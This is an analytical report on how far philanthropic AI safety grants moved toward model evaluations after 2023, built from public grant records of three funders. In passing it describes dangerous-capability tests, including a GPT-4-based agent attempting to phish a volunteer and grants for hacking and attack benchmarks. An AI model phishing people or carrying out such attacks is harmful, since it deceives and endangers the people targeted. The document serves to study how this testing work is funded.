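# How far philanthropic AI safety funding has shifted toward evaluations since 2023: what the public grant data show

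## Who are the three funders, and what do their grant records show?

Private donors fund part of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and some of their money goes to testing AI models. The public can partly check whether donors moved money toward testing after 2023, because three funders publish lists of their grants: Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund. None of the lists has a column for testing, so anyone who wants a total has to read the entries and decide which ones count as testing.

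An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model a web browser, ask it to find a suitable house on a property site, and record whether it succeeds.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Open Philanthropy cited several in a 2023 request for proposals (a public call for applications on a stated subject). One was MLAgentBench, in which most tasks require the model to improve a smaller model or other software and are scored by the size of the improvement.

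A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model has abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In an example from the same request for proposals, researchers had an agent (a model with tools and the freedom to act) built on OpenAI's GPT-4 try to phish a volunteer, or trick them with a fake message. The agent researched its target online and wrote a reasonable email, but the accompanying web page it built looked unconvincing.

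### Whose money it is, and who decides

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest of the three. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. When it announced its new name, it reported that the couple had given over $4 billion with its help, to causes ranging from malaria to farm animals (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors supply a growing minority of its funds. According to its review of 2024, they provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed that year.

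Program officers, who specialize by cause, investigate and judge grants. For goals that are hard to measure, such as reducing the risk of catastrophe, they rely more on qualitative comparison and ranking than on formal cost-effectiveness estimates. They find most grants through their own research rather than through applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of who funds the field. The digest counts 226 public grants worth about $400 million in 2025, an average of about $1.8 million each.

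The yearly total has grown so quickly that the choice of year matters a great deal. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and bringing them into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

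Coefficient Giving's $351 million and the *Bulletin*'s $400 million are both totals for 2025, and they differ at least partly because they cover different things. The *Bulletin* added up the public grants of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient Giving totalled a portfolio that it defined itself, and its description of that portfolio leaves out AI policy. The expected AI safety total for 2026, about $1 billion, is also separate from the amount Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts that amount at over $1 billion.

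The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself in *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* as a "virtual fund" that organizes applications and assessments to help donors decide where to give. The donor in its 2025 round was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve assessors scored the applications through a procedure called the S-Process, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each assessor and made some final adjustments. The results table has 88 lines, with recommendations ranging from $15,950 to $2,035,000 and a median of about $240,000.

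The Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly totals depend on what is included. The 2023 and 2024 figures below are sums of the separate rounds in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The fund gave the 2025 figure itself when it announced that year's recommendations.

| Year | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $21M in the first half; $21.29M in the second, of which Lightspeed Grants organized $9.62M | $42.3M, or $32.7M without Lightspeed |
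| 2024 | $19.86M in the main round; $4.1M for safeguards built into computer hardware | $24.0M |
| 2025 | One round | $34.9M |

Tallinn asked the fund to include grants from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program, in the 2023 announcement. If those grants are counted, giving fell between 2023 and 2025; otherwise, it rose slightly. The 2024 figure is a minimum. The fund also set up an Initiative Committee that year, which makes grants without taking applications, and the figure excludes its grants because the announcements include no total for them.

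These totals also cover more than AI. The 2025 recipients include several biology projects and a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigns 89 recipients to one or two causes each and puts the AI share at 86%, which would be about $30 million. The estimate is reasonable, though it rests on one person's reading of the recipients' websites.

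The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller and mostly backs individuals and new projects. It takes donations from the public and from larger funders, and a small team of fund managers, many part-time, has chosen the grants. When EA Funds, which houses it, announced in 2026 that the fund was closing, it counted more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. That averages roughly $42,000 a grant and a little under $4 million a year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives the usual grant range as $5,000 to $200,000 and guesses that recent annual giving was about $3 million, but warns that the fund had not published a payout report for a long time.

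The three funders differ greatly in scale. Open Philanthropy's 2023 request for benchmark proposals closed after $25 million in grants, over two-thirds of what the Long-Term Future Fund has given to all causes in its lifetime. Adding the three lists together would therefore mostly describe Coefficient Giving's grants. The smaller funders could change their priorities completely without much effect on the combined share going to evaluations.

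### What one record contains

Open Philanthropy's downloadable file, which DataHub has copied as *Open Philanthropy Grants*, has five columns: the grant, the organization, the focus area, the amount and the date. It has no column for purpose, so a reader has to infer the purpose from the grant's title. In the list for Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* program, a $37,000 grant titled "SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements" is easy to classify. The same list has a grant of $1,610,178 titled "SeedAI — General Support". Recipients may spend general support on any of their work, so a reader has to find out elsewhere what SeedAI does. Another entry, for research at the University of Texas at Austin, has no amount.

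Some grants for evaluation work also have titles that don't mention it. Longterm Wiki's *Surge AI — Data Production for AI Safety Research* reproduces the longer description of one Open Philanthropy grant, which paid $126,250 for data that a researcher needed for a project on capability evaluations of language models, among other topics. The title contains neither "evaluation" nor "benchmark", so a keyword search of the five-column file would miss the grant. Only someone who read the full description would classify it correctly.

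The focus area is of limited use for sorting grants because "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" covers policy institutes as well as laboratories. The label also changed when Coefficient Giving took its new name and turned its program areas into funds, and the AI fund is now called Navigating Transformative AI. The Surge AI record has the new label at the top and the old one in its text. Anyone filtering grants from 2023 to 2026 needs to include both labels.

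The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list has other columns. Longterm Wiki keeps a copy in which they are round, source, organization, amount, receiving charity and purpose. The 2025 entry for METR, a nonprofit whose main work is testing AI models, shows how they look in practice:

- Source: Jaan Tallinn
- Organization: Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)
- Amount: $548,000
- Receiving charity: Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc.
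- Purpose: General support

The records list no focus area and give the funding round instead of a date. The purpose column provides little detail. In the 2025 table, all 88 entries in that column begin with "General support", and some add only the name of a project or team. Readers therefore have to rely on what they know about the organization to judge whether an entry relates to evaluations.

Small projects often have no legal entity of their own, so an established charity receives the money for them. For instance, AI Lab Watch received its 2025 recommendation through Lightcone Infrastructure, which also has a much larger entry for itself. Grouping the list by receiving charity would merge the two entries.

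The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists each grant's recipient, amount, award period and a short project description. Most of its grants pay for specific projects, so the descriptions are often more informative than "general support". The database leaves out grants that the fund and the grantee agreed to keep private.

### Recommended, committed and paid

The amount in a grant record may be a recommendation (advice to a donor to give), a commitment (a promise of money, which may go out in instalments) or a payment (money that has reached the recipient). The three lists, and the totals that the funders publish about themselves, mix these stages.

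Open Philanthropy described its database as a list of grants and investments that it had "recommended", which fits its role as an adviser to Good Ventures, which gave the money. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists many of the same grants and sorts them by "Date of Award", the date of a decision. The annual figures of $168 million and $351 million are commitments. A grant that Open Philanthropy recommended to Good Ventures, its main funder, very likely went ahead, so the gap between recommendations and awards is probably small. The last payment can come years after the commitment.

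Of the $34.92 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute in its 2025 round, only $6.74 million, about a fifth, had gone out by the time of the announcement, all of it through early awards known as Speculation Grants. Another $9.71 million was in matching pledges. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* defines these as commitments to match outside donations at a set rate, up to a ceiling, so the money goes out only if the outside donations arrive. The fund also warned that some recommendations might never become grants, because they could prove too difficult or slow for Tallinn to complete.

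METR's $548,000 entry combines a $120,000 Speculation Grant with a $428,000 matching pledge. More than three-quarters of the amount therefore depended on METR finding other donors, and a count that treats the full sum as money received in 2025 could be far too high. Counting recommendations can also understate funding. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, has a recommendation of $289,000 in the same table but had already been awarded $433,911 as a Speculation Grant. The fund left such excess amounts out of its $34.33 million total for recommendations but included them in its $34.92 million total for expected distributions, which is why it published two totals for one round.

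Many grants last longer than a year. Open Philanthropy, for example, expected its benchmark grants to run for six months to two years. But each record has one amount and one date, with no column for duration, so the whole sum is normally counted in the year of the decision. The Surge AI contracts covered two years and appear as a single entry. Open Philanthropy also revised their amount in March 2024, so copies of the list downloaded before and after the change could give different totals.

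Suppose a testing group receives $2 million in December 2024 for two years of work. The list shows $2 million for 2024 and nothing for 2025 or 2026, though the group does nearly all of the work in those later years. Evaluation grants may therefore fall from one year to the next only because the large recipients were not yet due for renewal. With a few dozen relevant grants a year, some of them in the millions, a single renewal can noticeably shift the annual share. Totals over two or three years are safer to compare, but the period since 2023 is short enough to contain only a few of them.

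## Which grants count as evaluation grants?

The funders' lists don't label evaluation grants, and outside compilations don't supply the missing information. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives one total per funder, with no breakdown by type of research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey of the field's research agendas, has a heading for evaluations, but its figure for publicly announced funding in 2023 and 2024 is "N/A. Tens of millions?"

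Every total therefore depends on someone's sorting rule. Using two rules shows how much the choice matters:

- The narrow count covers grants whose stated purpose is evaluation, plus general support to evaluation organizations, which are bodies whose main work is testing AI models, such as METR or Apollo Research.
- The wide count is the narrow count plus all general support to organizations for which evaluation is one of several activities.

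A grant to Friedrich Schiller University Jena clearly belongs in the narrow count. Open Philanthropy recommended €786,060 (about $829,000) over two years for a benchmark of whether AI agents can solve problems about the structure of organic compounds. Open Philanthropy has sometimes used a stricter standard. Its *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations requires new benchmarks to be relevant to global catastrophic risk. The narrow count omits that requirement because a reader can rarely judge relevance from a grant record.

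The true figure could still be below the narrow count or above the wide one. In *Apollo Research General Support*, the record of a $2,178,700 grant, Open Philanthropy describes Apollo as a developer of evaluations but also mentions governance and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The narrow count includes the whole grant, so it probably includes some work that isn't testing. The wide count misses any testing funded by a project grant with a vague title, such as the $885,000 that Open Philanthropy lists for "AI Safety Research" at the University of Texas at Austin.

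### The hard cases

General support to organizations with mixed work affects the count most, because these grants are often large. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and also runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Open Philanthropy's list has a $70,000 grant to Epoch for improvements to FrontierMath, which belongs in the narrow count, and $4,132,488 in general support for 2025, which belongs only in the wide count because the record doesn't show how much of it paid for tests. But *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists Epoch under evaluations, alongside METR and Apollo, and anyone who agrees that testing is Epoch's main work would move the whole $4.1 million into the narrow count.

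Demonstrations of dangerous capabilities are also hard to classify because they can start from the same experiment as a dangerous-capability test, such as asking a model to break into a computer. A test has to record failures as well as successes, while a demonstration needs only one striking success. Longterm Wiki describes Palisade Research as making concrete demonstrations, for example of autonomous hacking, to inform policymakers and the public. The *Shallow review* includes demonstrations under evaluations but mentions Palisade under a neighboring heading, for researchers who attack models to see how they behave. Palisade studies what models can do, so grants for its general support fit the wide count. A grant that only paid someone to present existing results to officials would fit neither count.

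Forecasting AI progress isn't testing, though it often relies on test results. Judging by its title, Open Philanthropy's $3.6 million grant for "AI Trends and Impacts Research" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology belongs in neither count. Nor does the $750,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The $125,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended to the Forecasting Research Institute for three months of "operationalizing and forecasting red-line evaluations" is a harder case to classify. Operationalizing a red line means turning a danger threshold into something people can test. That is part of designing an evaluation, so the grant fits the narrow count, though a reader interested only in tests that someone ran would leave it out.

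Some biosecurity groups, such as SecureBio, also test AI models. The narrow count includes SecureBio's $37,000 grant for benchmark improvements and $18,548 for an "AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard". Neither count includes the $3.43 million for its Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for signs of new pathogens. Good Ventures lists the observatory under biosecurity, so filtering for AI grants excludes it. This doesn't change either count, but the same filter would also exclude a model-testing grant if the funder had listed it under biosecurity.

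SecureBio's general support is less clear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $754,000 for it in 2025, which fits only the wide count. The fund also recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a project that screens orders for synthetic DNA. That money belongs in neither count, although SecureBio is the receiving charity.

Governance researchers often write about who should run evaluations and what a company should do if a model fails one. According to the grant-listing site Granted AI, a Coefficient Giving call for AI governance proposals included model evaluations under "technical AI governance", alongside work on standards. A grant from such a call could fund a new test or a paper on how regulators should use tests, but only a grant for the test would count. Both counts exclude general support to a policy institute, such as Open Philanthropy's $2,995,207 to the Centre for the Governance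 of AI, unless the institute tests models itself.

Grants for auditing tools are borderline cases. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign $615,000 for "Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits". Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. They could help an auditor check a company's claims about its model, but they don't measure what the model can do, so this grant is best not counted as an evaluation grant.

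General training programs belong in neither count, although they contribute to evaluation work indirectly. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* credits graduates of MATS, the Astra Fellowship, LASR Labs and ERA-AI with contributions to evaluations, interpretability and research on loss of control. MATS alone trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year, but the grant records don't show how many work on evaluations, so assigning a share of its budget to evaluations would be a guess. If those graduates later join METR or Apollo, both counts already include the general support that pays for their work. A course devoted to testing does count. Open Philanthropy's $100,000 grant for an "AI Red-teaming Bootcamp" at the University of California, Berkeley fits the narrow count because red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures.

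### Three ways to sort the grants

The quickest way to classify a grant is by its title. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post, used this method for most grants and put evaluations and benchmarking at 68% of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2024. Its author spent a few hours on the analysis, occasionally looked for more information, and acknowledged that there were "definitely errors". The post also combines its categories into larger clusters, including "Forecasting & Evaluating", so the cluster totals don't show evaluations separately.

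Sorting grants by title tends to miss evaluation work. The Apollo and Palisade grants are titled only "General Support". On one page of 25 Open Philanthropy grants, several of them labelled 2025, no title contains the word "evaluation" and three contain "benchmark". Someone who knows the recipients will sort the grants better than these word counts suggest, but the result then depends on that person's knowledge as well as the titles.

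A keyword search of the purpose text finds more. It picks up Apollo, because the funder's description includes "evaluations". It can also pick up the grants in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*, which supported work led by Owain Evans on whether models have situational awareness, or knowledge of what they are and what situation they are in. The title doesn't mention testing, but according to the purpose text, the research will "evaluate" models. A search for "evaluat" would find this record, but a search for "evaluation" would miss it.

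Keyword searches are weak mainly because they match words rather than activities, so they miss some evaluation grants and return unrelated ones. Open Philanthropy's *Palisade Research General Support*, the record of a $1,680,000 grant, describes research on hacking, deception and persuasion without using "evaluation" or "benchmark", so a search for either word would miss it. A search for "benchmark" across all causes would return the $350,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for a "Global Farmed Animal Benchmark", a report comparing countries' legal protections for farm animals. Filtering by focus area would exclude that grant, but not AI grants whose descriptions mention evaluations only in passing. It also wouldn't show how much of a grant to a relevant recipient, such as Apollo, is for testing.

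Keyword searches don't work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round because the word "evaluation" appears in the results table only in METR's full name.

The third method, reading about the recipient, takes longest and is the only one likely to identify Palisade, but it tends to overcount. Tests and benchmarks get published and attract attention, so an organization with one well-known benchmark can look like an evaluation organization even if most of its staff do something else. A website also describes what an organization does now, so a reader in 2026 may count a 2023 grant as funding for work the recipient only took up later. The outside analyst who sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recipients by cause looked only at their last two years of work, partly because many earlier grantees had since moved into AI, and the same precaution makes sense for evaluations.

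The three methods work best in sequence. Some grants can be classified from the title, and more from the purpose text. Only the rest require research into the recipient, preferably using the recipient's own description of its work from around the date of the grant. Anyone publishing a total should also publish how they classified each grant, since many could reasonably be classified differently.

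### How to report a range

No sorting method can divide a general support grant between evaluation and other work. The same problem arose in the cause-area analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, where some recipients worked on two causes. Its solution, which is easy to copy, was to estimate a range for each cause. The minimum includes only recipients that the analyst was highly confident worked mainly or solely on that cause. The maximum adds the full amount for every recipient that had the cause as one of its two, and the best guess is the midpoint of the range.

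| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2M | $30.6M | $29.4M |
| Biosecurity | $2.3M | $2.9M | $2.6M |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03M | $0.29M | $0.16M |
| Various | $1.3M | $2.9M | $2.1M |

The midpoint is a convention, because nobody measured how the mixed recipients spent their money. The AI maximum exceeds the minimum by $2.46 million, the combined amount for all recipients with two causes. The midpoint assigns half of that sum to AI, whatever share the recipients actually spent on it. A practical advantage of the convention is that the four midpoints add up to the $34.2 million the analyst was sorting, while the minimums add up to less and the maximums to more.

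For AI as a whole, the assumption makes little difference because the minimum and maximum are each within about 4% of the midpoint. The analyst, who claimed no special expertise on most recipients, expected corrections to change any cause's share by only a few percent. But the analysis sorts by cause and doesn't separate evaluations from other AI work, so METR is in the same row as the AI Policy Institute and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

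The same method produces a much wider range for evaluations. On the page of 25 Open Philanthropy grants, five totaling $0.91 million fit the narrow count: $680,000 to Daniel Kang for research on AI benchmarks, the Berkeley bootcamp, the FrontierMath improvements and the two small SecureBio grants. Adding Epoch's general support brings the wide count to $5.04 million and the midpoint to $2.97 million. Half of Epoch's grant accounts for more than two-thirds of that midpoint. If SeedAI also turned out to test models, its $1.6 million in general support on the same page would raise the wide count to $6.65 million.

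The two ends of a range like this are more informative than the midpoint, and it helps to name the recipients responsible for the gap. Comparisons between years also require classifying each recipient the same way throughout, unless its work has changed. Treating Epoch as a mixed organization in 2023 and as an evaluation organization in 2025 would add more than $4 million to the 2025 narrow count, even if the funder's priorities had stayed the same.

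## What evaluation work did Open Philanthropy fund from 2022 to 2024?

Open Philanthropy awarded most of the evaluation funding traceable in its records for 2022 to 2024 through a single request for proposals to build benchmarks for AI agents. It announced the request in November 2023 and made nearly all of the grants in 2024. Measuring how far giving rose also requires a figure for the years before, and that figure is much less reliable.

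### The baseline for 2022 and 2023

In September 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended an evaluation grant of $397,350 to Matthew Kenney to develop tests of how well agents built on language models can speed up AI research and development. The date comes from the record of a follow-up grant, Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)*.

Even Kenney's grant is an awkward baseline, because Open Philanthropy credited it to the benchmark call, which opened two months later. Open Philanthropy was probably already making grants while it drafted the call. If the grant is counted under the call, the confirmed total for earlier evaluation work is zero.

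Zero is a poor estimate of actual spending, though, because the confirmed grants include no general support to evaluation organizations. Any such grant to Apollo Research in those years would raise the baseline.

METR is harder to classify because it began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that also does theoretical research. General support to ARC while the team was there would belong only in the wide count, unlike later general support to METR as an independent organization.

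A conflict of interest also kept the team out of the benchmark program. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, is married to Ajeya Cotra, who led the call at Open Philanthropy. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cotra wrote that ARC Evals couldn't apply for this reason. Open Philanthropy still pointed applicants to METR's example tasks and software, so METR's absence from the program's grants isn't evidence that the funder thought poorly of its work.

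The safest way to report the baseline is therefore "at least $397,350", with a warning that it contains no general support.

### Why Open Philanthropy asked for agent benchmarks

The call opened on 10 November 2023, when *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023) announced it and a smaller one on forecasting. Some experts thought that agents built from language models would outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries.

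Open Philanthropy argued that existing benchmarks couldn't settle the disagreement. Most consisted of self-contained questions. Of the few that tested agents, some used games, whose connection to real work is debatable, and most of the others used small tasks such as finding a fact on a website. An agent could do all of those tasks perfectly and still be far from able to do a job. Skeptical and worried experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament had even predicted the same scores on two well-known benchmarks, so their disagreement was about something else.

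Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks that could help predict when AI agents might replace people in major professions, cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, or greatly accelerate research, especially research on AI itself.

Each applicant had to propose a set of tasks in which an agent acts on some outside environment, such as a computer or the internet, and had to report how at least one existing agent performed. Open Philanthropy gave priority to three properties:

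- **Construct validity**, meaning that the score reflects the thing it is supposed to measure, in this case the likely impact of agents on the real world. Tasks taken from actual professions had an advantage.
- **Consequential tasks.** The hardest ones should take a human expert a few hours or more.
- **A continuous scale**, so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. On several earlier benchmarks, scores had jumped from under 10% to over 50% in a short time, which gives little warning. Partial credit for unfinished tasks was one suggested remedy.

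In return, applicants could give up some qualities that benchmark designers usually want. A task could cost thousands of dollars to run or need a human grader, and ten or twenty tasks could be enough, compared with 812 in WebArena, an earlier benchmark of web tasks. Open Philanthropy expected to pay between $300,000 and $3 million for each benchmark, partly because the kind it wanted is expensive to build.

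Open Philanthropy excluded tests of a model's values, ethics or fairness from the program, along with tests of whether it refuses harmful requests. The $25 million total it reported on 26 July 2024, when it noted that the call had closed, was therefore for measuring what agents can do rather than what they tend to do. Apollo Research, which also tests alignment, or whether models behave as their developers intend, received general support from Open Philanthropy outside the program in May 2024. A broader call followed in 2025.

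### The companion call on forecasting

The smaller call, Open Philanthropy's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, closed on 3 May 2024 after $2 million in grants. It invited almost any research, other than agent benchmarks, on the effects of systems built from large language models (LLMs). Applicants could, for example, run a randomized trial of whether AI tools make workers more productive, or poll the public on how they use these tools.

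Two of the call's grants are easy to identify. Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University $266,805 for a database of the ways people use language models. It also gave Rethink Priorities $115,887 for surveys and interviews on the same subject, according to the record reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use*. The two grants total about a fifth of the $2 million. Some of the remainder funded a panel of experts forecasting AI's capabilities and economic effects. Good Ventures also lists a May 2024 grant of $532,400 to Metaculus for forecasting tournaments, under the AI focus area, but doesn't connect it to the call.

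The narrow count excludes this money because the projects study people, either by recording how they use AI or by collecting their predictions about it. The distinction is not always clear, since the call also invited projects that would gather existing benchmark results in one place. But including the entire $2 million would add only 8% to the benchmark program's $25 million.

By contrast, the $100,000 that the Forecasting Research Institute received from the benchmark call belongs in the narrow count, because the models make the forecasts and the researchers score them.

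### How much of the $25 million can be traced?

Open Philanthropy usually named the call in its descriptions of the grants made through it. The table lists 17 grants described this way and leaves out one from 2025. The last column gives the publisher of each description. Some of the dates come from Good Ventures and Longterm Wiki.

| Recipient | What the project tests | Amount | Award date | Record |
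|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology research | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | Cyberattack skills | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| New York University | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | Cybersecurity | $1,721,079 | October 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | Scientific research | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
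| Algorithmic Research Group | AI research and development | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Stanford University | Ideas for machine-learning research | $880,000 | May 2024 | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton University | AI research and development | $863,143 | September 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois | Hacking | $800,000 | January 2024 | Good Ventures |
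| Boston University | Machine-learning research | $756,396 | July 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Office work on the web | $547,452 | March 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge in America | Data science | $517,693 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Straumli | Cyberattack skills | $400,000 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthew Kenney | AI research and development | $397,350 | September 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
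| ETH Zürich | Attacks on defended AI models | $130,000 | Unconfirmed | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasting | $100,000 | Unconfirmed | Good Ventures |

These grants total $18.87 million, about three-quarters of the $25 million. That leaves roughly $6.1 million without a named recipient, though the $25 million is presumably rounded. The three largest grants make up 42% of the traced amount.

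The traced share depends partly on which grants Open Philanthropy counted in its total. Three grants in the table, worth $3.64 million, have award dates after the closure notice. Open Philanthropy had probably decided to make them by then, or at least set the money aside. If its total covered only grants awarded by 26 July, the traced amount would fall to about $15.2 million, or 61% of that total.

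The omitted grant from 2025 is a clearer case, because the funder can hardly have included it in a total published in July 2024. Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* records $265,000 awarded in April 2025, about nine months after the call closed, and credits it to the same call. The grant continued the Illinois project, which Kang also led.

Some of the untraced money may have gone to grants whose descriptions don't name the call. Four grants are candidates. Friedrich Schiller University Jena received about $829,000 for the chemistry benchmark, and Good Ventures lists $739,866 to the University of California, Berkeley, for a software engineering benchmark. Open Philanthropy's database lists $606,600 to FutureSearch for a forecasting benchmark and $470,731 to the University of California, San Diego, for an evaluation of AI persuasiveness. If all four came from the call, the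 traced amount would rise to $21.5 million, or 86%.

If a grant's description doesn't mention the call, that is weak evidence that the grant came from elsewhere. Longterm Wiki's copy of the description of Stanford's research-ideas grant mentions the call, but a version Open Philanthropy published does not. Contracts could explain more of the gap, because Open Philanthropy typically didn't publish pages for them.

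All four candidates belong in the narrow count, wherever the money came from. Adding these grants to the program's reported $25 million may count them twice. Adding up only named grants avoids this problem but misses any grants the funder never listed.

For 2024, the named grants total at least $20.8 million: $17.84 million from the call with confirmed dates in that year, $2.18 million for Apollo and $0.74 million for Berkeley. That is more than fifty times the confirmed baseline for 2022 and 2023 combined, but the ratio is nearly meaningless because a single general support grant in 2023 as large as Apollo's in 2024 would cut it to about eight. The rise in benchmark funding is real, because the program was new and large. It is far less certain how much evaluation funding rose as a whole, and for the same reason there is no reliable earlier share to compare with the 68% that an outside analyst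 estimated for 2024.

### General benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests

The cyber grants fund the clearest tests of dangerous capabilities. Stanford, New York University, Maryland, Illinois and Straumli received money to measure hacking or closely related skills, although Maryland's grant is described only as "cybersecurity", which could include defense. ETH Zürich's small grant fits this group reasonably well, since it funds tests of whether agents can devise attacks that defeat published defenses. The six grants total $8.07 million, or 43% of the traced money.

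On a strict reading, the other 11 grants, worth $10.81 million, went to general capability benchmarks. Five of them, worth $3.91 million, are hard to classify as anything else. They cover general scientific work, software engineering, office tasks, data science and forecasting.

Another five grants, worth $3.95 million, fund tests of whether models can do AI research or parts of it, such as proposing ideas for experiments. This ability harms nobody directly, but Open Philanthropy listed a large acceleration of AI research among the extreme capabilities it wanted warning of, because rapid progress could leave little time for precautions. Counting these grants as dangerous-capability work for that reason would raise that category's share to 64%.

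The remaining grant gave FutureHouse $2.95 million to test how well models do biology research. Its description doesn't mention weapons or pathogens, but some of the same skills could help a person make a biological weapon. There is therefore a case for moving this grant too, which would raise the share to 79%. The stricter figure of 43% is a better measure of money clearly aimed at severe harm, because it doesn't require guessing how much a general research skill contributes to a catastrophe.

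### Did the program help people build more capable agents?

Two weeks before the funder noted the closure, forum user defun (2024) objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* that at least two grants had gone to professors who also develop agents. Karthik Narasimhan, who led Princeton's software engineering project, described his goal as building intelligent agents. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded All Hands AI, a company developing an agent that writes software on its own.

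The concern is that money meant to make AI safer could help make it more powerful. It could also apply to the largest grant in the table, because Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* describes FutureHouse as a nonprofit whose mission is to build semi-autonomous AIs that can do scientific research. Together, the three grants come to $4.54 million, about a quarter of the traced money.

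Before it opened the call, Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that better measurement could speed up AI development, for instance by revealing commercial uses and attracting investment. Cotra acknowledged this risk but thought the benefits were larger, because good tests could show people how close powerful AI was and support precautions that take effect when models reach a certain level of ability.

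In September 2023 she asked 47 relatively senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI whether they agreed. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four didn't know. Their first reactions had been less favorable, with 16 liking the plan at once and 11 feeling torn.

The respondents who published their reasons had different worries. Nate Soares, who had no overall view, thought evaluations might create a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for responding when a test revealed a dangerous ability. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said his answer depended on how much the program would pay for training agents. He objected to the idea of a $5 million training run but was fairly comfortable with runs under $1 million.

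The survey is useful evidence that few people in the field wanted to stop the program. But some respondents may have found it awkward to object, a weakness that a commenter raised at the time. Cotra chose the respondents, told them her own view and knew who had answered, and she had considerable influence over funding in their field.

The survey was about whether the call was a good idea, so it also doesn't answer defun's narrower question of who should receive the money. On that question, Open Philanthropy relied mainly on its eligibility rules, which excluded projects whose main aim was to build a better agent. Some agent-building was unavoidable, because a weak agent can make a capable model look incapable. Max Nadeau, who helped draft the call, told applicants in a webinar that most of the effort should go into measurement.

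The rule is sensible, and a finished benchmark gives the funder something to inspect. But the rule covers only the work the grant pays for. Once FutureHouse has a good test of biology research, it can use the scores to improve its own agents, and so can any other developer with access to the test.

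## Did two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's 2024 technical safety money go to evaluations?

Evaluations probably didn't receive two-thirds of the money over the whole year. An outside analyst's estimate of 68% was about right for the grants Open Philanthropy had published by late October 2024. In the funder's own full-year figures, agent benchmarks account for about half. Most of the difference is money for other kinds of research that the analyst's count didn't include.

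### How the analyst reached 68%

When *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* appeared, 2024 had about two months left. Its author took four steps:

1. Download Open Philanthropy's list of grants.
2. Keep only the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".
3. Label each remaining grant "Policy" or "Non-Policy" and treat the non-policy grants as technical AI safety.
4. Sort the technical grants by research area, mostly from their titles.

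"Technical" therefore covered everything except policy, including some forecasting and fieldbuilding. The author found $28 million in technical grants for 2024, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks. The rest went to areas such as interpretability and robustness (how well a model performs under attack or in unfamiliar conditions).

The author also compared the money for everything except evaluations across three years:

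| Year | Technical grants excluding evaluations | Change from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1M | |
| 2023 | $43.4M | −30% |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8M | −83% |

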